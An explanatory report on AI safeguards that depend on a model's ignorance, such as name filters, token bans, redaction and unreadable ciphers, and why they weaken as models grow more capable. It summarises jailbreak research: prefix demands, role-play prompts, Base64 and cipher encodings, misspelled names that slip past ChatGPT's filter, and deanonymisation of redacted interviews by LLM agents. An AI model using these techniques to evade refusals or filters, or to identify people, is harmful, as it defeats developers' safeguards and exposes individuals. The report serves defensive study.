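# Safeguards that depend on what an AI model does not understand, and how they change as models improve

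## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on a model's ignorance?

AI safeguards are measures that developers take to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Some safeguards against misuse work only because the model lacks an ability or a piece of knowledge. For example, the model may be unable to read a request that a user has encoded, may understand a rare language poorly, or may never have learned the fact the user wants. This protection can be real, and it often requires no work from the developer. But developers spend much of their effort making models less ignorant, usually for reasons unrelated to misuse. A company that improves its model's Zulu for Zulu speakers also improves the model's grasp of harmful requests in Zulu. The question is whether the protection then disappears, and whether anything replaces it.

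### How a model learns, and how it learns to refuse

This report is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) divide the making of such a model into stages. Pretraining, the stage that uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, while an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Models get most of their general knowledge from this stage, including things nobody set out to teach them, such as how to read Morse code.

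Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of chosen material, which developers use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply in full or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. In the paper's example, two prompts asked for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 answered the prompt that looked like an engineering exercise and refused the one that bluntly asked how to do it. For GPT-5, OpenAI shifted the focus of the training from the user's apparent intent to the safety of the answer itself.

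A jailbreak is a way of phrasing a request so that a model answers it despite being trained to refuse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across many categories of harmful request, in every system it tested. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, finding one now takes more expert time for some models than it used to.

Scale and capability are easy to confuse. Scale means size: how many parameters a model has, and how much data and computing power went into its training. Capability means the tasks that a model can do and how well it does them. For years the two rose together. Since January 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvement has come increasingly from training methods applied after pretraining and from letting models spend more computation on each answer, and less from size alone. A model may therefore become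 able to work out a garbled request without gaining a single parameter. (To say that a model "understands" a request implies nothing here about inner experience. It means that the model's output reliably tracks what the request asks for.)

### Three kinds of safeguard and a test that sorts them

An ignorance-dependent safeguard works only while the model fails to understand, know or infer something. For example, a model that cannot understand a request written in cipher will not give a harmful answer to it, even without being trained to refuse.

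A capability-neutral safeguard is one whose strength does not depend on how much the model understands. For example, a model that has not been given permission to send email still cannot send it after becoming better at chemistry. Bengio and colleagues describe a broader version called sandboxing, in which the operator restricts how an AI system can affect the outside world, for instance by blocking it from posting to the internet.

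An understanding-dependent safeguard works only if the model understands what a user is asking and why the answer may be harmful. Refusal training is the main example, and o3's two answers about the pyrotechnic charge show what happens when the model only partly understands.

A safeguard depends on a model's ignorance if it protects less well when the model improves and the safeguard itself stays the same. If it protects equally well, it is capability-neutral. If it protects better, it draws on the model's understanding.

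This test is hard to run because companies seldom change one thing at a time. Yuan and colleagues wanted to compare two kinds of safety training, but o3 and GPT-5 also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so the researchers trained an extra pair of models that differed only in their safety training. Testing whether a safeguard depends on a model's ignorance requires the opposite control, in which models of different ability get the same safety training. When the safeguard is itself a piece of training, keeping it fixed means repeating the same recipe on the better model.

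Other schemes classify safeguards differently. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) separates gating a capability, where the model has the harmful ability but access to it is restricted, from shaping capabilities, where developers ensure that the model lacks the harmful knowledge. This distinction is useful for describing what a developer does, but not for predicting what will happen when the model improves. Gating includes both refusal training and structured access, in which the developer serves a dangerous model only to authenticated users. Better understanding should help refusal training, but it makes no difference to a login check.

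A scheme closer to the present one comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists four arguments in order of the increasing power of the AI that each has to cover:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting;
- control: it could not do so given the measures around it;
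- trustworthiness: it could, but it behaves as it should;
- deference: credible AI advisers vouch for its safety.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that developers will rely on inability arguments at first, because the methods for making them are relatively well established. It also predicts that these arguments will stop working as systems cross one dangerous threshold after another.

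An ignorance-dependent safeguard resembles an inability argument but has a much narrower basis. An inability argument covers a whole system, and a developer who relies on one will presumably keep testing whether it still holds. An ignorance-dependent safeguard may depend on one gap in an otherwise capable model, such as not knowing a particular cipher or language, and an ordinary update can close that gap without anyone checking for it. Ignorance-dependent safeguards resemble the other arguments less closely. Control measures, for instance, may include a monitor that has to understand what it screens, and such a monitor is not capability-neutral in the way a missing permission is.

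### Two ways in which refusal training fails

When a model's ignorance no longer works as a safeguard, the next safeguard is usually refusal training, so it matters how that training fails. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as the two causes of failure. To test this, they built attacks based on each cause and tried them, along with existing attacks, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their main set contained 32 harmful prompts from the companies' own safety testing. The distinction between the two causes has lasted, although the models are long out of date.

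Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can set these goals against one another. For example, a user can demand that the reply begin with an eager phrase of assent. The demand is harmless in itself, so training in instruction-following makes the model likely to obey it. A refusal after such an opening would be very unusual in ordinary text, so pretraining makes the model likely to carry on. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of the harmful prompts under this attack. When the experimenters replaced the eager phrase with a plain greeting, the share dropped to 6%, compared with 3% with no attack.

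This failure comes from what the model's training rewarded, not from ignorance, since the model understands the request. Wei and colleagues did not expect scale to fix it either. They pointed to the training objective of InstructGPT, on which OpenAI based GPT-4. That objective penalized moving away from the pretrained model and rewarded performance on pretraining text, so even during safety training the developer was trading safety against other aims.

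Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has abilities that its safety training does not cover. These gaps arise because pretraining data are larger and far more varied than safety training data. A model may be able to follow a request in an odd format or roundabout wording, for example, without having seen any examples that taught it to refuse such requests. The best-known case is encoded text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow requests encoded in Base64, whereas GPT-4 could, and it answered some that it refused in plain English.

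While a model cannot read some kind of input, its ignorance protects against harmful requests in that form. Mismatched generalisation begins when the model learns to read that input but its refusals do not extend to it. The model's new knowledge then exposes a gap in the coverage of its safety training.

As models improve, one of these failures can become less common while the other becomes more common. With one popular role-play prompt, which works mainly through competing objectives, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave on-topic answers to 97% of the harmful prompts and GPT-4 to 75%. Elaborate attacks that combined several techniques, including encoding, failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not follow them, but the best of them succeeded on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4.

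The role-play prompt never worked on Claude v1.3, but Claude also refused a harmless request in the same wrapping, so it was apparently reacting to the prompt's form rather than its content. Such a refusal comes from the model's training and looks as if it depends on understanding, but it requires hardly any, and rewording the prompt may be enough to get past it. At least one of the other attacks did get past Claude on each of the 32 prompts.

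### A product of three numbers

A small piece of arithmetic makes it easier to see how these effects combine. It is an expository device, and nobody has fitted it to data:

chance of a harmful answer = d × (1 − r) × c

Here d is the chance that the model reads the request correctly, and r is the chance that it then refuses. The last factor, c, is the quality of the answer if the model does not refuse, from 0 for useless to 1 for fully usable. (For the product to be a chance in the strict sense, c has to stand for the chance that the answer is good enough to use.)

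Ignorance can lower two factors in this product, d and c. A cipher or a rare language keeps d low. Removing knowledge from a model, or never teaching the model that knowledge, keeps c low. Refusal training acts on r instead.

Each factor has a precedent in the way researchers score jailbreaks. For d, Wei and colleagues used an "unclear" class for replies that were neither refusals nor on topic, including those where the model had not understood the prompt. The rest of the product resembles a formula in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which multiplies (1 − refused) by the average of two scores, for how specific and how convincing the reply is, because a useful harmful answer requires a model that is both willing and able to give it. The paper's results support counting quality. On 1,361 replies that human labellers had rated from 0 to 1, a method that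 only searched for refusal phrases overrated the harm by 0.48 on average, while the paper's own rubric was off by 0.01.

The jailbreak itself can also lower c. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named the resulting loss in answer quality in the title of their paper, *The Jailbreak Tax*. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss is smaller for more capable models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an average loss of 33.1% for Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for its much stronger Opus 4.6 at the maximum thinking setting.

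Now take three invented models and give each the same harmful request in some unusual form.

| Invented model | d (reads it) | r (then refuses) | c (quality) | d × (1 − r) × c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | about 2% |
| Middling | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | about 51% |
| Strong | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | about 5% |

The weak model almost never refuses a harmful request, but it is nearly harmless because it rarely understands what the user wants. The mid-range model understands most requests but has hardly learned to refuse them in this form. The strong model understands nearly all of them, recognises that they are harmful, and refuses. Danger can therefore peak in the middle of the capability range, and someone who tested only the weak and strong models would find little danger in either and miss the peak.

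The hump appears because d × c does most of its rising before the share of understood requests that escape refusal falls much. Between the weak and the middling model, d × c increases about 26-fold, from 0.025 to 0.64, while that share drops only from 0.9 to 0.8. After that, d and c can't rise much further, because neither can exceed 1. Between the middling and the strong model, their product rises by less than half, while the share that escapes refusal falls by a factor of 16.

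Past the hump, the result depends on r, the share of requests the model understands but refuses. If the strong model keeps the middling model's refusal rate of 0.2, the result is about 74%, the worst figure of all. To match the weak model's 2%, the strong model would have to refuse nearly 98% of the requests it understands. Experiments would have to show whether real models' refusal rates rise that far. Wei and colleagues doubted that scale alone would be enough, and argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

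A capability-neutral safeguard would multiply every row by the same factor. If an identity check turned away nine in ten of the people who meant harm, the three results would fall to a tenth of their values, about 0.2%, 5% and 0.5%, and the peak would stay in the same row.

The figures also describe a single attempt. Twenty independent attempts, each with a roughly 5% chance of success, would give the attacker about a 61% chance of at least one success against the strong model. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated attempts do help the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* counts attacks that try many variants among those effective on many public models. Ignorance may be the sturdier protection in this one respect, because a model that cannot decode a cipher on the first try will probably also fail on the twentieth, while a model that refuses most of the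 time may comply once.

Treating r as a yes-or-no event is the crudest simplification in the product. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a standard test for jailbreaks, counts refusal only as an intermediate signal. A reply may open with a refusal and still provide harmful material, or it may sound cooperative and contain nothing usable. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give a general overview where a detailed answer would be dangerous, which makes such mixed replies more common by design. The product can treat such a reply as an answer with a low c, but r alone would understate how well the safeguard was working.

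## Do bans on names, words and tokens work on a model that can say the same thing another way?

The crudest way to stop a model from making an unwanted statement is to ban the words it would normally use. A developer can add such a ban in minutes without retraining the model. But the ban blocks only a specific string of characters. The harm usually comes from what the string refers to, and a capable model may have many other ways to refer to the same thing.

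### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not finish a reply containing the name "David Mayer". According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), it deleted the text it had already shown and displayed the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Users looked for other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

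Some of these people had complained about false statements about them. ChatGPT had wrongly said that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery. According to Fortune (2023), his lawyers said that he had reported the bribes and was never charged. Hood threatened to sue for defamation, and the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica suggests that the name filter may date from then. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment claim against Turley and cited a newspaper article that never existed. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) wrote that he chose not to sue and that OpenAI never contacted him.

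The reasons for the other names are less clear. Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, had written about using European privacy law to make OpenAI delete its data on him, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, did not know why his name was on the list, and nobody has explained Faber's. ChatGPT handled the name of Mark Walters normally, although the radio host had sued OpenAI for defamation. Techdirt disputed Ars Technica's claim to know why the filter covered these names, saying that Ars's reporting added little to existing speculation.

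OpenAI explained only the block on "David Mayer". It said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it lifted the block in early December. It told The New York Times only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy when it came to the other blocked names (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024).

The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. So the models could write the names, and a separate rule in the ChatGPT app cut off the output when one appeared. The rule was also imprecise. The privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) reports that OpenAI said it could not correct the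 date, and could block the man's name only by blocking everything else about him too.

This filter keeps the string "Brian Hood" off the screen however capable the model is, because it only matches characters. But if the aim is to stop ChatGPT from spreading falsehoods about Hood, the filter depends on the model's ignorance, since it works only while the model refers to him by name.

Disguising or describing a blocked name in the prompt did not help ChatGPT users when the natural answer was the name itself. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error still appeared when a user asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left. Presumably ChatGPT decoded the name and the filter then caught it in the reply. A model too weak to reverse the letters would not have triggered the filter. The cartoonist Ted Rall found his own name blocked after he had accused ChatGPT of libel.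 In *ChatGPT Is Disappearing Its Enemies*, he recounts that when he asked for the winner of a prize he had won or the author of a book he had written, ChatGPT either refused or gave a false answer.

Changing the spelling of the name in the reply may have been enough to get past the filter. A reader of Turley's blog asked ChatGPT "Who is Prof Turley?" and reported getting a full biography of "Jonathon" Turley, with an o in place of the second a. This is a single anecdote, but a filter that compares letters would be expected to miss the altered name. The Wall Street Journal notes that ChatGPT also answered questions about "David de Rothschild", although his full name is David Mayer de Rothschild and many users had taken him to be the target.

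A better model has more ways to point to a person without naming them, because it has memorised more facts that could describe them. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models, from 410 million to 70 billion parameters, on facts about 200 people, by checking whether each model assigned a true fact a higher probability than invented alternatives. Larger models had memorised more, especially about people with a large presence on the web.

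Improving the model can also remove the reason for the ban. In 2025 noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. By then OpenAI had let ChatGPT search the web for information about people, and it had stopped making the claim. In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb still objected that the false information might remain inside the model, and that blocking a name only hides such information from users.

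The filter harmed people who had nothing to do with any complaint, because many people are called David Mayer. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a David Mayer in the class could not have used ChatGPT to sort the class list. Another David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, spent his last years with frozen payments and disrupted travel because a Chechen rebel had used the same name as an alias. The New York Times could not establish whether his case was connected to the block.

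The filter also gave strangers a way to interrupt other people's conversations. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint lettering in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A website owner could have kept ChatGPT from handling a page by adding a forbidden name to it. Goodside's trick required a model that could read the faint letters, so this side effect grew as models improved, even though the rule had not changed.

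### What happens when a developer bans a token

A token ban acts earlier than ChatGPT's filter, as the model generates each token. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The program then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

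To ban a token, the developer sets its score to minus infinity before the softmax step. Raising e to minus infinity gives 0, so the program can never draw that token. Softmax then divides by a smaller total, which makes every other token's probability larger.

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "Before the storm the sky turned", and a developer has banned the American spelling "gray". The numbers are invented, and the example is simplified to four possible tokens.

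| Token | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability before the ban | Probability after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gray | 2.64 | 14 | 0.70 | 0 |
| dark | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| overcast | 0.69 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| grey | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

The ban removes 0.70 of the probability and leaves 0.30, so the British spelling rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. The probabilities of all the remaining tokens rise by the same factor, about 3.3, so their order stays the same. Whatever in the sentence made "gray" likely still raises the probability of "grey".

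The ban lowers the chance of getting the word in either spelling on a single draw from 0.75 to 0.17. But a user who asked for five fresh samples would see "grey" at least once about 60% of the time. The result also depends on how the model had spread the remaining probability. If "grey" had started at 0.20 and the other two words had shared 0.10, the model would write "grey" two times in three after the same ban.

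A softer version subtracts a fixed amount from the word's score. Subtracting 5 from the score of "gray" would cut its probability from 70% to about 1.5%, and the other words would gain almost as much as under a full ban.

The calculation covers one token, but a reply has hundreds. A model pushed from "gray" to "dark" can still convey gray by continuing with "the colour of wet slate". Tokens also don't match words one to one. A word may have separate tokens for its capitalised form and for its form after a space, and the model may be able to spell it out from fragments. Banning the fragments too will interfere with unrelated words. For example, banning "hood" could stop the model from writing "neighbourhood" if its vocabulary splits the word there.

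One would expect better models to get round token bans more easily, because they know more synonyms and are better at steering a sentence towards a meaning. That expectation rests on reasoning from the arithmetic and not on a measurement across models of different sizes. A direct test would apply one list of banned tokens to several models from the same family and have readers judge how often the banned idea still came through. It would also have to check the quality of the replies, since a ban that leaves only wrong words available makes the model wrong. (Developers also use word lists to remove documents from training data, which is a different safeguard because the model then never learns from those documents.)

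### Blocked names in image generators

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether image generators can draw copyrighted characters from descriptions that don't name them, using 50 characters from Batman to Pikachu. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named such a character, but it drew some of them from descriptions of about 60 words that left out the name.

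Most of the counts come from Playground v2.5, an open-source image model with no such block. OpenAI's GPT-4V classified whether each picture showed a recognisable character, and it matched the majority verdict of human judges on 82.5% of a sample of 200 pictures. Prompts with the character's name produced about 60% of the characters, and the 60-word descriptions produced about 48%, so even with names perfectly blocked, descriptions would still have produced about four-fifths as many characters.

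Much shorter prompts worked too. The researchers searched the captions in LAION, a large collection of captioned images from the web, for the words that appeared most often with each character's name. Five of these words worked almost as well as a full description, and twenty worked better. "Videogame, plumber" was enough to produce Nintendo's Mario. The model had learnt to associate ordinary words with a particular character, and banning names does not remove that association.

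Misspelling the name, however, hardly worked. When the researchers changed one random letter, Playground v2.5 drew only 8 of the 50 characters, and with three changed letters it drew 1. A misspelling that got past a list of banned names would therefore usually have failed to produce the character as well, because the model did not understand it. An image model that understood misspelled text better would presumably lose that protection, though He and colleagues did not test this. They tested several image models but did not rank them by ability, so their results can't show whether blocking names works less well on stronger ones.

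As a second safeguard, DALL·E used a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before the image model received it. He and colleagues imitated this step by having GPT-4 rewrite prompts that contained the characters' names. Playground v2.5 then drew 14 of the 50 characters, down from about 30. The number did not fall further because GPT-4 could describe a character without using the name. One of its rewrites for Mario, for example, left out his name but described a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls. On average, the rewrites that failed contained more of the words associated with the character than those that succeeded.

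Rewriting worked best when combined with negative prompts, which tell an image model what to avoid. When the researchers put the character's name and ten associated words into the negative prompt, the count fell to about 4 of 50. The pictures still matched the general request, such as "a cartoon mouse", as well as before.

This defence requires the system to work out which character the user has in mind. The researchers tried asking a language model whether a prompt resembled any copyrighted character. On 200 descriptions of characters and 200 ordinary prompts, it was right 95% of the time, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the ordinary ones. Used this way, the language model is a simple guard model, a separate model that screens requests. It judges the description, whereas the name filter could only compare spellings. These results come from 2024 systems and don't show how today's image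 generators would score.

### Taking the names out of a text

Redaction applies the same idea to the text that a model reads. Before releasing interviews or forum posts, an organisation removes names, places and employers, hoping that nobody can tell who is speaking. The deleted details are gone from the text however capable a reader is, but the speaker stays anonymous only as long as readers cannot identify them by combining the remaining clues.

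Language models are good at piecing together personal details from indirect clues. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked them to infer details such as age, income and location. In one example, a writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make these turns.

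Stronger models inferred more. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 got 51% of the details right, the 70-billion version 66%, and GPT-4 85.5%. The cleaner comparison is between the two Llama models, which come from one family, because GPT-4 differed from them in much besides size.

The researchers then used a commercial tool to redact every place, person, organisation, date, age and number it could detect, and tested GPT-4 again. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly 55% of the time, down from about 86%, even though the tool was supposed to have removed every mention of a place. Human labellers had graded each detail from 1 to 5 by how hard it was to infer, so the results can show at which difficulty levels redaction helped.

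| Difficulty for people | GPT-4, original text | GPT-4, redacted text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% | 41.1 |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% | 19.0 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% | 13.6 |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% | 31.6 |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% | 7.7 |

Redaction helped most where the writer had more or less stated the fact, and least at level 5, where the model had to infer it from slang and context. Level 4 is an exception to this pattern because inferring a detail there often required looking something up, such as the name of a local event, and the tool had deleted many of those names. Staab and colleagues tested the redacted text only on GPT-4, so the study does not show how much more effective redaction would have been against a weaker model.

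Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used agents, meaning models that can search the web and act over many steps, to identify people rather than just infer details such as their city. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, handles and other direct identifiers. The agent named 226 of them correctly, and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

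Those users had never tried to hide, and the researchers had left in details such as their institutions, so they were easier to identify than most anonymous writers. The researchers ran a harder test on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists and got 2 wrong, but the researchers had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

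In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues also measured how much reasoning contributes by matching Hacker News accounts to a fixed pool of LinkedIn profiles. They set the threshold so that 99% of the proposed matches were correct. An older statistical method found 0.1% of the true matches. A search for profiles with similar content, based on summaries written by a language model, found 4.4%. Having a model reason about the best candidates raised this to 45.1%. The researchers note that a skilled investigator could have used the same clues. The cost of an investigator's time had protected most people.

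Nobody can be sure which identifications are right when the redacted interviews are with real people. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by using 822 artificial interviews, generated from public information about real people whose identities were known. It tested 15 model configurations, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

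Taking away web search reduced the success rate, but three open-weight models still identified between 15% and 28% of the people from memory alone. This fits Staufer's finding that models retain facts about individuals.

Masking names and other entities in the interviews did little to prevent identification. In a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, 85.3% were still identified by at least one model after masking. Counting any model's success favours the attacker, but a real attacker can also try several models. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, halving the average accuracy. Even so, several reasoning models dismissed the resulting contradictions as errors in the transcript.

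Instructing the models to respect privacy reduced accuracy the most, from an average of 75.1% to 21.6%. Accuracy here measures only whether the answer named the person. Of the answers that withheld the name, 37% came from models that had already found it in their searches, and 58% still described what set the person apart. A reader could type such a description into a search engine, much as a ChatGPT user could have learnt about a blocked person from a reply that never used the name.

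Wen and Li also explored using records of successful attacks to find the phrases that reveal a person's identity, so that an editor can remove those phrases before release. An editor who relied on this would need to repeat the search with each stronger model. Removing phrases from interviews already published comes too late, because copies of the old version remain available to every later model.

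## Is a model safe from encoded requests that it cannot read?

A user encodes a request by replacing its letters with other symbols according to a rule, and anyone who knows or guesses the rule can decode it. An encoded request gets past a list of banned words because none of those words appears in it. But the model has to read the request before it can give a harmful answer, and a weak model usually replies with nonsense or answers a different question.

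This protection ends when the model learns the encoding rule. If its refusal training covered only plain text, the model may then decode a harmful request correctly and answer it, a failure known as mismatched generalisation.

The amount of harm depends on how often the model refuses a request after reading it. This rate is r in the product d × (1 − r) × c, where d is the model's ability to read a request and c is its ability to answer it well. Researchers have measured r less thoroughly than d or c.

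### A weakness that appeared only in larger models

In 2023, Wei and colleagues recorded the change by sending their 32 harmful prompts in one standard encoding to three models and sorting the replies by hand.

| Model | Answered on topic | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each answered one of the 32 prompts (3%) when the prompts were written in plain English. When the prompts were encoded, GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered 3%, but GPT-4 answered 34%. GPT-4 refused two-thirds of the encoded prompts, so its refusal training partly carried over.

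The same researchers tried a simple cipher that GPT-4 mostly failed to follow, with 62% of its replies unclear. They suggested that GPT-5 might be able to read it, and warned that every new ability of this kind would give developers more to defend.

According to Bin Safi's summary in *Recoverable but Unused* (2026), Youliang Yuan and colleagues found in 2024 that a cipher works as an attack only if the model can decode it. Brian Huang and colleagues reported the same year that attacks written in invented codes were more effective against more capable models.

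The codes a model can read seem to depend heavily on what was in its training data. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) tested how closely five models could recover texts encoded in nine schemes, from children's codes to modern encryption. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1 on three simple codes. OpenAI's GPT-4o matched it on two of these, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.66 at best. No model scored above 0.12 on the other six schemes. One of those six is simple enough for a child, but it is rare in web text, and a message encoded in it takes up about eight times as many tokens as the original.

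Decoding ability depends on more than a model's size. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, decoded much better than the larger GPT-4o. Most models in that study still scored near zero on complex ciphers.

Models still cannot read some encoded text. *Rashid* (2026) tested a model on enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French without giving it the key. The model guessed each time that the original language was English, and its attempts to recover the text were hardly better than chance. Well-made encryption should stay unreadable to any model that lacks the key, however capable the model is.

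A model's inability to read some codes offers a developer little reassurance, because the attacker chooses the code and will look for one that the model can read. The protection holds only if the model cannot read any usable code that its refusals do not cover, and a list of codes it fails to read provides little information about the codes it can read.

### How much of a model's ability survives a jailbreak

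Having to decode a question may make a model answer it badly, which is one source of the jailbreak tax. To measure the tax, researchers have to prevent refusals from affecting the results. Souly and colleagues described two ways to do this. Researchers can apply the jailbreak to harmful questions and put them to a model that refuses nothing, or apply it to harmless questions and put them to an ordinary model.

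Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic took the second route on a large scale. They collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, from published papers, Anthropic's bug bounty programme and expert testers, including the British and American government institutes. They applied each jailbreak to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly in biology, and gave the altered questions to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They ran Opus 4.6 again at maximum thinking effort. Because a real attacker would look for the best way to phrase a question, they tried ten phrasings and kept the best score, both with and without the jailbreak.

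They defined the loss as follows:

relative degradation = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak ÷ accuracy without it)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Haiku 4.5 got 64.6% right without a jailbreak and an average of 39.1% with one. Its relative degradation was 1 − 39.1/64.6, or 39.5%. The table gives the same calculation for the weakest and strongest configurations, using the paper's accuracy figures.

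| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5: without → with | Loss | Opus 4.6, maximum thinking: without → with | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (hard science) | 64.6 → 39.1 | 39.5% | 92.4 → 87.3 | 5.5% |
| WMDP (biology related to weapons) | 82.2 → 55.1 | 33.0% | 89.9 → 87.8 | 2.3% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 → 32.7 | 31.7% | 71.9 → 67.4 | 6.3% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7 → 37.5 | 30.2% | 66.7 → 66.7 | 0% |
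| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6 → 39.7 | 31.1% | 97.0 → 73.2 | 24.5% |
| Mean | | 33.1% | | 7.7% |

The 7.7% owes a great deal to one benchmark. Without CloningScenarios, the strongest configuration lost only about 3.5%.

CloningScenarios also shows that a larger relative loss of accuracy under a jailbreak doesn't always mean better protection. Attackers care about how good the answers are, and turning thinking up to the maximum raised the accuracy of jailbroken Opus 4.6 on this benchmark from 62.7% to 73.2%. The relative loss still grew, from about 17% to 24.5%, because accuracy without a jailbreak rose faster, from 75.8% to 97.0%. On all five benchmarks, jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking beat Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak.

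For weak models the formula probably understates the damage, because a model that could not read the questions would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If we subtract 25 points from each GPQA Diamond score as a rough correction, Haiku 4.5 lost about 64% of its accuracy above chance and the strongest configuration lost about 8%.

Much of the difference between models comes from decoding. In transcripts of GPQA Diamond questions from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, the researchers found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and correct answers. Opus 4.5 could read four ciphers in the set that Haiku 4.5 could not. For jailbreaks without a cipher, the loss fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up, Sonnet 4, then stayed in single figures. For complex ciphers it fell more gradually, and a few jailbreaks remained hard for every model.

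A model that can read the question may still reason worse about it. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by comparing scores with and without it. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall, and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. The average loss across all models was 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Among the three most capable models, losses tended to be larger on benchmarks that needed more reasoning. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear pattern, presumably because it often failed before it could start reasoning. They treat the trend as suggestive because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in other ways.

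They suspect that decoding and reasoning compete for the same capacity, though they did not test this. Longer jailbreaks did reduce accuracy more, while the strangeness of the text made no clear difference. They cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues, which found that models could translate a cipher accurately and still struggle to reason in it.

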